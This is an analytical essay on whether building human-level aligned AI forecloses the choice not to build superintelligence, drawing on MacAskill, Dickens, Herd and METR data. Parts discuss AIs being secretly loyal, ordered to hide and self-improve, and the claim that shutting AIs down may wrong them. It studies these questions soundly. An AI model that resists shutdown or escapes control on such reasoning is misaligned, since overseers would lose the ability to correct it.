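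MacAskill contrasts this aim with two older ones. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and try to build it, as people have done since Plato's *Republic*. Later generations have found many of these ideal societies appalling. Other people distrust grand visions and prefer to fix the most urgent problems one by one, an approach that the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill likes a lot about this approach but doubts that it can guide a society that faces many huge problems at once and must decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to find cures or slow it down for safety.

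A commenter on the forum version, MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), asked when viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both want peace, wealth and knowledge. The two might differ over settling other stars. This isn't an urgent problem today, so a protopian would leave it alone, but a viatopian might restrict it early because later generations might be unable to dislodge the first settlers.

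### What a viatopia would need

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. Forethought's essay suggests there are also societal primary goods, which help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. MacAskill's examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to gain from trade and to avoid war and other wasteful competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

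He adds a provisional list of conditions that would help a society steer toward good futures. A wide variety of futures should stay possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and public deliberation should let better arguments win over time. Decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

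David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The analogy with Rawls gives a partial answer, because people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that they don't want to die in a pandemic. But the steering conditions are less neutral than the goods. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live has little reason to want everyone to reconsider their values, and may think it dangerous. Dai pointed out that people also disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He added that moral debate is partly a competition for status, though few participants want to admit it.

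Mathers also noticed that the list leaves out concentrated power and wealth. MacAskill addressed this a month later in his interview with Wiblin, where he treated the distribution of power as one of the main questions about viatopia.

The commenter who asked about protopians also proposed a fairly simple viatopia with competitive markets, laws against monopoly and taxes on harm. Ord replied that economic theory guarantees less than people think. Without market failures, markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. A good outcome might first require a radical redistribution of wealth, which the commenter agreed was an important part of the plan.

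MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists several essays from the following months on related subjects, including a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and an international project to build artificial general intelligence.

### Survival and what comes after it

The reasoning behind viatopia comes from MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), the series starts from two claims: improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring survival, and the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. The underlying model multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the share of the possible value it would then achieve.

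Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, would achieve 10% of what it could, the top of MacAskill's range.

| | Calculation | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% |
| Remove the whole 20% risk of extinction | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
| Raise the achieved share to 12.5% | 0.8 × 0.125 | 10% |
| Raise the achieved share to 100% | 0.8 × 1 | 80% |

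Raising the share from 10% to 12.5% is therefore worth as much as removing a 20% risk of extinction. Any 25% improvement would be worth as much, whatever the starting share, because removing the risk also multiplies the total by 1.25. The low starting share matters because it leaves so much room for improvement. From 90%, a 25% improvement would be impossible. From 10%, raising the share to 100% would add 72 percentage points to the total, 36 times as much as removing the extinction risk.

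These figures don't show how hard either improvement would be. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but nobody has tested a way to raise the achieved share from 10% to 12.5%, and it would be hard to tell whether one had worked. Raising one factor can also lower the other. If a worldwide authority raised the chance of survival to 95% but lowered the achieved share to 8%, the total would fall from 8% to 7.6%. According to MacAskill, many people who worry about existential risk favor concentrating power to get through the dangerous period, and this is one way they could be wrong.

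The forum version of the viatopia essay gives a stricter definition in the same terms. It defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that is also the benchmark in the table, and extinction counts as zero, a society with an 80% chance of survival would have to achieve an average of at least 62.5% of the possible value if it survives. Our own society, at 8%, is far from being a viatopia.

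### Four ways to keep futures reachable

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay in the series, proposes four ways to keep options open. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and that some of his ideas may be harmful.

One way to keep good futures reachable is to prevent autocracy after advanced AI, since a ruler could close off futures he would not choose. A leader could staff the government with AI systems loyal only to him, hide that loyalty in systems that seem neutral, or restrict the best tools for strategy and cyberwarfare to a small group. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting even senior executives' access to it. He also worries about democracies, because a government has less reason to listen to people when its economy and army no longer need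 them.

For that reason, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, he would rather see a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than the United States alone. If each of five members had a 30% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others, there would be about a 0.2% chance that all five would do so and a 16% chance that a majority would. The real risk is probably higher, since the same technology would tempt leaders in all five.

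Another measure is to delay the large-scale use of space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that seized resources within the solar system could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie further out, around other stars. MacAskill suggests restrictions on using resources both within the solar system and beyond it, perhaps taking effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. They would leave open the possibility of many countries deciding together how to share space, or whether to divide it up at all.

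Such a delay would depend heavily on the United States. In a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter announced in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether it could then lock rivals out of space.

MacAskill also wants new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. This would let better-informed successors choose different arrangements, for example on what rights AIs should have. Thomas Jefferson held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and their being temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later,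 and those agreements took effect four years after that.

Calendar time may be the wrong measure for setting when laws expire. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into ten years, a twenty-year law could stay in force through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill therefore suggests that laws could instead expire after society has done a certain amount of computation. Expiry dates would also end good laws. If a ban on AI-assisted coups lapsed after twenty years, for example, someone planning a coup could wait until then.

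The last measure is to slow the intelligence explosion, which would keep open the futures that depend on voters, courts and parliaments having time to act. A leading country could choose not to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. It could also require that humans make the key research decisions, or agree with other countries to limit how many chips and power stations they build each year. Each country would be tempted to cheat, but MacAskill is fairly hopeful because political leaders have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months, and rivals would probably detect cheating through their spies in time to respond.

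The measures partly conflict. MacAskill considers speeding up AI development in democracies to stop autocracies from dominating, but this makes it harder to slow the explosion. Several of his plans for slowing the explosion need one country or project to be far ahead, which would also put that country or project in a good position to seize power.

### Short pauses that grow

*Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a forum post, combines temporary commitments with slowing down. It starts with a one-month pause, like the one MacAskill sketched for his international convention, but the pause can be extended. By the end of the month, the leading country may see that it needs another month, then several more, and its leaders would make each decision with better information and AI advice. A convention could similarly write a constitution that lasts a year and use that year to negotiate the next one. A one-month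 pause is much easier to get than one lasting decades, and extensions could still allow as much time for reflection as needed.

Each renewal would have to be longer than the last. If the first pause lasted a month and each later one were twice as long as the one before, six renewals would take the total past ten years. If each renewal had a 90% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed 53% of the time. Renewing one month at a time would take 119 renewals to reach ten years, and even with a 99% chance for each, the pause would last that long only about 30% of the time.

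The post also describes how the same process could work for a tyrant. A government that can hold power for ten years uses them to secure twenty more, and then forty. One commenter was worried by the resemblance, because constitutions that last a month, then a year, then longer can also lead gradually to lock-in. Unlike the tyrant, the people in charge are supposed to keep reconsidering, but each extension also gives them more time to make sure they never have to. Another commenter expected opponents to see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. Those opponents would be right, since the post recommends extending the pause for as long as people keep finding that they need more time.

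### Is never building one of the options?

MacAskill's definition of viatopia does not mention superintelligence, but his essay is about what should come after it, and he offers viatopia as a guide for the transition. Dai reads viatopia as coming after superintelligence, and the title of the forum version supports this reading. One could also reasonably read viatopia as possible before or after superintelligence, because MacAskill counts the long reflection as a possible viatopia and Ord places the long reflection before superintelligence. On that reading, a society with only tool AI could qualify.

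Tristan Katz, commenting on MacAskill's forum version, objected to offering a "positive vision" of a transition that involves immense risks. He compared it to someone describing a good nuclear future just before the bomb was invented and not saying that the best course was to delay. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay might not be possible, and that people find it easier to act on a specific goal than on a warning.

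The stricter definition allows a society to keep the option of never building superintelligence, but does not require it. Suppose a society has irreversibly built superintelligence, with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction. Its expected value is 60% of the maximum, so it counts as a viatopia, even though its members can no longer choose to go without superintelligence. A society with a 50% chance of each outcome would barely qualify. MacAskill gives a different version for people who doubt that value can be measured this way. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, so both of these societies would fail it.

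The option to refuse superintelligence can be worth keeping even if every near-best future includes superintelligence. In the first section's example, refusing was worth 0, yet waiting was better than building at once because it kept open the chance to refuse after learning the truth. Supporters of the tools-first order could therefore accept most of MacAskill's list and ask him to include refusal among the futures that should stay possible.

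### Stable and open at once

Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that two of his goals were in tension, and MacAskill agreed. MacAskill wants to lock in an open-ended process, which is easier if lock-in is easy, but also to stop anyone from locking in an outcome, which is easier if lock-in is hard. He uses "lock-out" for a commitment meant to keep options open. The US Constitution, at its best, is an example, because it protects free speech and lets the country adapt. A ban on settling other star systems before 2100 would be another. It would be a big decision, but it would leave the larger question of settlement to people who might be better able to answer it.

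A ban on space settlement until 2100 would close off much less than settlement would, because settlement would still be possible afterwards. But enforcing the ban would require someone to have the power to stop every launch until then, and they might use that power for other purposes.

A different answer is to spread stability and openness across many communities. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" in which people form communities with different ideals and can leave whenever they like. MacAskill mentions it as a possible viatopia. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, sorts such worlds by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. If cultures are strong but borders are closed, people are stuck where they are. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one culture may spread everywhere, and if neither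 supports variety, society stagnates. Nozick's world needs strong cultures and fairly open borders, and AI could make that combination hard to maintain. A community afraid of AI propaganda would have good reason to censor outside information, and might end up stopping its members from leaving too.

So some authority would probably have to guarantee the right to leave. MacAskill gives another reason for such an authority: people underfund moral public goods, which are things they value for moral reasons but not enough to pay for alone. A million people might each be willing to give up a dollar if that meant a million dollars for the poor, but each does better by their own values if the others pay and they don't. He thinks it's unclear whether advanced AI would solve this problem. Some people might even change their own values so that they no longer wanted to contribute.

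A viatopia would then need an authority strong enough to enforce a few rules but too weak to add others. Constitutional democracies have managed this fairly well at times, but their rulers have always depended on the people they ruled to work and fight. MacAskill himself says advanced AI could end that dependence.

### When some of the options are terrible

Having more possible futures doesn't always make a society better off, since some of them may be horrible. MacAskill's definition avoids this problem by using expected value rather than the number of options. But his list of recommendations still includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, so the question of when a society should close one off still matters.

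Suppose a society can reach four futures, worth 100, 60, 20 and −100. It has a 50% chance of picking the best and otherwise ends up in one of the reachable futures at random, so its expected value is 60. Closing off the worst future raises that to 80. But if people mistakenly close off the best one, it falls to about 27, so they should close off a future only if they are more than about 63% sure that it is the worst and not the best.

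If q is 0.9, they need to be about 91% sure. A society that expects to choose wisely later gains little from removing bad options now and loses a lot by removing a good one. Many people could be that sure about extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, but few could be that sure about what rights AIs should have or who should own the galaxies.

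## Does building intent-aligned AI remove the choice not to build superintelligence?

Closing off a future by mistake does less harm if people can reopen it. "Building advanced AI" can mean several things, some much easier to undo than others. A company might build an intent-aligned AI about as capable as a skilled person, someone might build superintelligence, or either system might spread to thousands of owners. Supporters of the tools-first order, however, believe that people could not reopen the choice about superintelligence after building advanced AI, which would put r, the chance of undoing a bad decision to build, close to zero.

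### What people would have to undo

Suppose one company has an intent-aligned AI of about human level and runs it only in its own data centers. To undo this, the company must turn the system off and delete or lock away its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A corrigible AI would allow this. But the researchers would still know how to build another, and their rivals would know it was possible, so society would also need a rule against rebuilding. After a few years, hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the system, which would make people reluctant to give it up, though they still could.

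Once many people have the weights, getting rid of the system means finding every copy, because anyone who keeps one can start again. Rebuilding also gets easier over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that takes a data center to train today would take 1/243 as much computation in five years, and a rule against rebuilding would have to cover much smaller computers.

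Superintelligence would be especially hard to undo because people would need its cooperation or that of whoever it obeys. If it obeyed nobody, people could not force it to stop. Even if its operators switched it off, that would not reverse what it had already done.

Building intent-aligned AI does not by itself remove the choice not to build superintelligence, but it does if the AI leads to superintelligence or spreads widely before anyone can stop it.

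### Fixed values or a master

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, by Michael Dickens, argues that people could not build an aligned superintelligence and then hold a long reflection with its help. Dickens argues that an aligned superintelligence either has fixed values or is corrigible. If its values are fixed, people must answer the moral questions they had hoped to postpone before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can take their time, but the first person to get hold of it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would let malicious people do enormous harm. Dickens expects that on the current path a few company or government leaders will end up with dictatorial control.

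The problem with fixed values is a little less severe because the values could include a procedure for working out what is good. Dickens thinks the best option might be something like coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, though he says no developer is working on it. People would not need to know in advance what is good, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them, and they could not correct a mistake afterward.

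There may also be a middle ground between an AI that is fully corrigible and one that acts on its own values. MacAskill wants advanced AI to be corrigible and also to have good, reflective values of its own. Such an AI might accept nearly all corrections but refuse to help with a coup. Dickens accepts that a middle ground may exist but thinks any solution is very far off.

The dilemma shows that r depends on who can reverse the decision to build superintelligence. An off-switch lets the people who control a corrigible superintelligence reverse it, but doesn't let anyone else do so. If the people in control have used the AI to take power, they are also the least likely to think that building it was a mistake.

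One commenter replied to Dickens that the remaining problem is ordinary politics with very high stakes. The commenter argued that a corrigible AI has to check with its owner, so it would lose a conflict with an independent AI that doesn't. If its owner asked for advice, it would probably recommend building an independent successor and putting that in charge. Eventually one system would rule, either by defeating the others or by merging with them under a compromise between their goals. If that system wanted what its owners would want on reflection, it would solve unemployment, animal suffering and everything else on Dickens's list to their satisfaction. People would then only have to make sure that the right owners were "in the room" at the start.

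Dickens found these steps reasonable but thought there was basically no chance that good people would win such a struggle, because power-hungry people would. He gave no evidence that the chance is that low. But even if good people would win, the commenter's reply doesn't help the build-first order much, because it implies that competition would replace corrigible AIs with ones that nobody can correct, which would lower r. The commenter also said that solving the political problem might require a pause.

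The prediction that independent AIs would win is uncertain. A developer far ahead of its rivals doesn't need to give up control for speed, and an AI that asks permission only for major steps would lose little time. Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily be good at philosophy. If it wasn't, even its owners might not get what they would want on reflection.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

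Dickens's dilemma does not apply directly to a human-level AI that people can still switch off. Extending it to the build-first order requires explaining how that AI would lead to superintelligence.

The most direct route is AI research. A company runs many copies of its human-level AI to look for better ways to train AI. It uses what they find to train a better AI on the same chips, and that AI continues the search. Intent alignment doesn't prevent this, because if the company wants a more capable system, an AI that follows its intent will try to provide one.

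Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 20% longer instead, they take 13 years. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest difference in the returns to research could decide whether a legislature has time to act.

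Theft is another way the choice could be lost. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. After such a theft, switching off a company's own AI might not end the danger.

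In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd describes a third route that assumes technical alignment succeeds. He expects the first general AIs to follow human orders, partly because this seems easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power. Those people could try to stop anyone else from building such an AI, which Herd calls a pivotal act. But if AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor everyone, which could fail or start a nuclear war. If they hold back, more and more people get AIs that can improve themselves. Any owner can then order an AI to hide, build factories, become more intelligent and attack. Whoever does this first probably wins, so even owners who would prefer peace have a reason to strike first.

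The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many actors own self-improving AI. Herd points out that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. If each owner of a self-improving AI had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of a year without an attack would be 91% with nine owners and 37% with a hundred.

A commenter objected that Herd can't claim both that a pivotal act is too hard and that the first attacker would win and keep rivals down. Herd answered that the act could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people would put it off while ruthless people would not. He later concluded that the first groups to control such AIs would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread. This correction is fair, but most people still don't get to choose whether superintelligence is built, because either a small group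 decides for everyone or a growing number of AI owners race to build it.

### How short the gap might be

All of these routes leave people some time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If that period lasts for decades, they can use intent-aligned AI to deliberate and then still refuse to build superintelligence. If it lasts for months, building human-level AI nearly amounts to building superintelligence.

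The most direct evidence comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing. From a simple extrapolation, Mowshowitz concludes that AI might be able to improve itself without people in less than a year.

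The range matters because progress that would take three years at the old pace would take 2.3 years at 1.3 times that pace and one year at three times that pace. A doubling so far also doesn't prove that the process is self-reinforcing, since a single large improvement in research tools could also cause it.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. When an outside analyst allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error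 in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at this pace that would shift any forecast by only about four months.

A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data on the tasks that AI completes inside companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam finds that the difference is growing, so real work could lag the benchmarks by much more than 18 months.

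OpenAI's own figures show uneven progress on real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so for now they can stop the process.

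AI is weaker where nobody can check an answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. METR did rate recent models as borderline above the bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This fits Dai's fear that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. If Dai is right, superintelligence could arrive before AI gives people much of the help with deliberation that they built it for.

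Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the gap will probably be longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself very rapidly using roughly the same chips and data. He doesn't think the evidence supports a higher estimate, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

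These views imply different values of r, though perhaps not as different as one might expect. Suppose that people could undo a bad decision half the time if the gap is long, but only one time in ten if it is short. Then r is 0.42 with a 20% chance of a short gap and 0.30 with a 50% chance. Suppose also that the choice has a 90% chance of surviving a wait, that people act on what they learn three-quarters of the time, and that L is still −20. Under the first section's formula, waiting is then better whenever r is below about 0.42. Erdil's odds of 20% therefore produce a tie, while odds of 50% favor waiting by about 4 points. These results depend as much on the assumed chances of undoing a bad decision as on the forecasts, and there is less evidence about those chances.

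### How a temporary advantage becomes permanent

A long gap would not help if someone used human-level AI to settle the question for good. The most detailed work on this is *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They say a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterward. This definition doesn't require change to be impossible, so a ruler who could give up power but almost certainly never will has locked in his rule. Humanity could likewise lock in building superintelligence before anyone built it, once the people with power were almost certain to go ahead.

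Rulers have found it hard to control the distant future because they die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials reinterpret their orders. Human-level AI could remove these obstacles. Suppose a dominant country wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It builds its police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AI. It stores copies of the AI's weights in several places, so no single attack can destroy them all. As its AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

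None of these steps obviously requires superintelligence, so a country could take them while its leaders were still deciding whether to build it. The steps also depend on an AI with fixed goals, but a country that began with a corrigible AI could order it to help build an incorrigible one.

Later technology could strengthen the arrangement. Rulers might live indefinitely, or staff the army with AI copies of themselves. People could also alter their own minds, for example so that no evidence could shake their faith in a religion or party. MacAskill thinks most of the beings we create will probably be AIs whose preferences we choose. A dictator could therefore have a population that sincerely approves of him, without spying on it. Such a population would vote to keep the regime if given the choice.

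Lock-in could still fail if rivals conquered the country, a new technology upset its plans, or its leaders made a serious mistake. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make all of these less likely. Forecasts would improve, and society might eventually run out of important inventions. If defense became much easier than attack, even a fairly weak state could hold its territory indefinitely. Since rulers can use a short hold on power to gain a longer one, the point of no return could come well before anyone could lock in anything permanently.

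MacAskill does not think all this is certain. His personal estimate is that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That would leave much undecided. But he thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to entrench their power once they can, because rulers have often tried to do so with worse tools.

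### Switching off someone who matters

Even if people can switch off an AI and want to, doing so might be wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the developments that will force society to make decisions that are hard to reverse. If an AI can suffer, or wants to go on existing, shutting it down could harm it much as killing harms a person. A company that runs millions of copies would be considering possible harm to all of them.

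People can reduce the harm of shutting down an AI by storing its weights instead of deleting them. They can then start it again later, so the shutdown may be more like sleep. A purely intent-aligned AI might also want to continue only because its operators want it to. But creating beings that are content to be switched off is morally uncomfortable too, for much the same reason as creating citizens who love their dictator.

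Rights for AIs would also change who decides whether to give up advanced AI. If AIs could vote and outnumbered people, that decision would be mainly theirs. MacAskill's proposed expiry dates for new laws would formally keep the question open, but a government might find it very hard to let rights lapse when millions of AIs holding them could object.

Some people might welcome a future in which AIs replace us. A commenter on Herd's essay described the argument that if AIs are conscious, creating more happy beings is good, and AIs can be happy more efficiently than humans and other animals, then AIs should take our place. The commenter considered this an existentially bad outcome but had met people who accepted it. Those people would see reversing the decision to build superintelligence as a catastrophe.

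This can lower r even if nobody proves that AIs have interests. If half the public believed that a shutdown was mass killing and the other half thought it was like turning off a calculator, the dispute alone could delay a shutdown until it was too late. People could reduce the problem by agreeing on how to treat such systems before building many of them, but they would then know even less about whether the systems have experiences.

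### Aligned AI as an enforcer

The best argument that building AI preserves the choice not to build superintelligence is that human-level AI could make a ban easier to maintain. It could ease the verification problem that bans on biological weapons already face, because AI inspectors could work without tiring and read far more records than people could.

Herd hopes that once leaders have talked to an AI more capable than they are, the danger will be obvious to them. They would then declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading such systems, share the benefits of those they already had so that other governments would join, and use their AIs to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. He mentions a suggestion that encryption could let AIs watch for violations everywhere without ending privacy, though he doesn't know if this is possible.

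Forethought's essay describes how two countries could make such a treaty binding. They would build all their police and military AIs to uphold it, and each would verify that the other had done the same. To verify this, researchers would need to understand an AI's weights well enough to read its goals from them, which MacAskill considers possible in principle. Neither government could then break the treaty just by changing its mind, because its own forces would refuse to help.

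If this worked, never building superintelligence would be more realistic after building human-level AI than it is now. Suppose it raised the chance of undoing a bad decision from 50% to 80% when the gap is long, and left it at 10% when the gap is short. Then r would be 0.66 if the chance of a short gap is 20%, and 0.45 if it is 50%. Both values are above 0.42, the point at which building first becomes the better choice in the earlier example. The argument could therefore reverse the conclusion, so supporters of the tools-first order need to answer it.

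One answer is that, during the gap, leaders would have to recognize the danger, negotiate, build the inspection system and bring in every country with the relevant chips before any of them went further. Herd also intends the refusal to be temporary. He wants the leaders to use their obedient AIs to work out how to give an AI good values, and then to launch an independent superintelligence before someone ruthless takes control. Others could use the same enforcement system to keep the ban, but the people running it would be best placed to end the ban.

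The inspectors would also be under pressure to become more intelligent, because a hidden project might be building something more intelligent than they are. Enough upgrades would produce the superintelligence that the treaty forbids. A fixed limit on the inspectors' ability would prevent that, but then the treaty would work only if they could find a hidden project early.

AI enforcement would also strengthen the earlier worry about a treaty that nobody can repeal, because AIs built to uphold a ban forever would be harder to overrule than any law. A system able to watch every data center would be useful to a dictator, so Dickens's question about who controls the AI applies to enforcement too.

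It is also unclear how much of this requires human-level AI. Specialized tools could check chip records or look for unusual power use, and people could build them without building a general agent. The enforcement argument therefore favors building first only if effective inspection depends on broad judgment and independence that such tools lack.

### Evidence that would change r

Evidence of a longer gap would raise r. For example, if the speedup at Anthropic stayed near twofold even as its models improved, that would suggest AI research is getting harder about as fast as AI gets better at it. A growing difference between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work would also suggest a longer gap. If METR measured a fourfold speedup next year, or found that AI could choose good research directions by itself, r should fall.

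Evidence about people's ability to stop is scarcer and probably more valuable. A company could provide some by withdrawing a profitable model over a safety concern and keeping it withdrawn while competitors gained customers. Two rival governments could test whether they can verify a small limit on each other's data centers. Companies could hire attackers to try to steal their models' weights. A theft of the most capable models would be strong evidence that nobody could recall them, as would the discovery that a developer had trained an AI to be secretly loyal to one person.

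Outsiders can't see some of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could accelerate other AI developers. That may be true, in which case publishing the evidence about how short the gap is could shorten it.

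## Would a tools-only period keep the choice open?

Superintelligence may be impossible to undo, but that is a reason to wait only if people can still choose later. A society that uses only tool AI could lose the choice if someone builds superintelligence anyway or if the restriction becomes impossible to lift. Both risks lower s, the chance that the choice survives.

### Why rivals might both hold back

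The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in a 2026 essay that the United States and China may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, although many people think they are. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, a country that races and wins faces a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival wins, the risk is 60%. If both go slowly, the risk is about 10%, and the resulting world order falls between the ones each country would have imposed.

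What each country should do also depends on how much it values these world orders. Suppose, using invented values, that each country rates extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, and a compromise at 70. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 16 = 33 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
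| Hold back | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 |

A country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Restraint is stable if both sides expect it. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to do the same, so even imperfect inspections could be useful. Carlsmith points out that predicting a rival is certain to race can also be self-fulfilling.

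Fairly small changes turn the example into a prisoner's dilemma. If a world led by the rival is worth only 10, the compromise is worth 55 and mutual restraint 49.5, slightly less than the 50 from racing alone. Mutual restraint also falls short, at 49, if going slowly lowers the risk only to 30%. So restraint is stable only if both countries expect the delay to make superintelligence much safer and neither thinks a world led by the other would be too bad.

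The incentives could also favor restraint more strongly than in a stag hunt. Suppose two racing countries would both build superintelligence, and their systems could fail independently. Humanity would then have a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of surviving. Joining the race would be worth 14, less than the 16 from staying out, so each country should hold back regardless of what the other does.

This assumes that leaders believe the risk is real. For a leader who sees no risk, racing alone is worth 100, while a mutual race and mutual restraint are both worth 70, so that leader will race and has nothing to gain from a treaty. Carlsmith accepts that false beliefs like this could make the real situation worse than either game.

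### A leading state and a trailing one

One of the two countries may start ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a trailing one that each decide whether to race or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state slower. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Losing control costs both states C. Technical uncertainty, σ, measures how unpredictable the race is, so when σ is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Let P be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. A state should pause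 alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

and should pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
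| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

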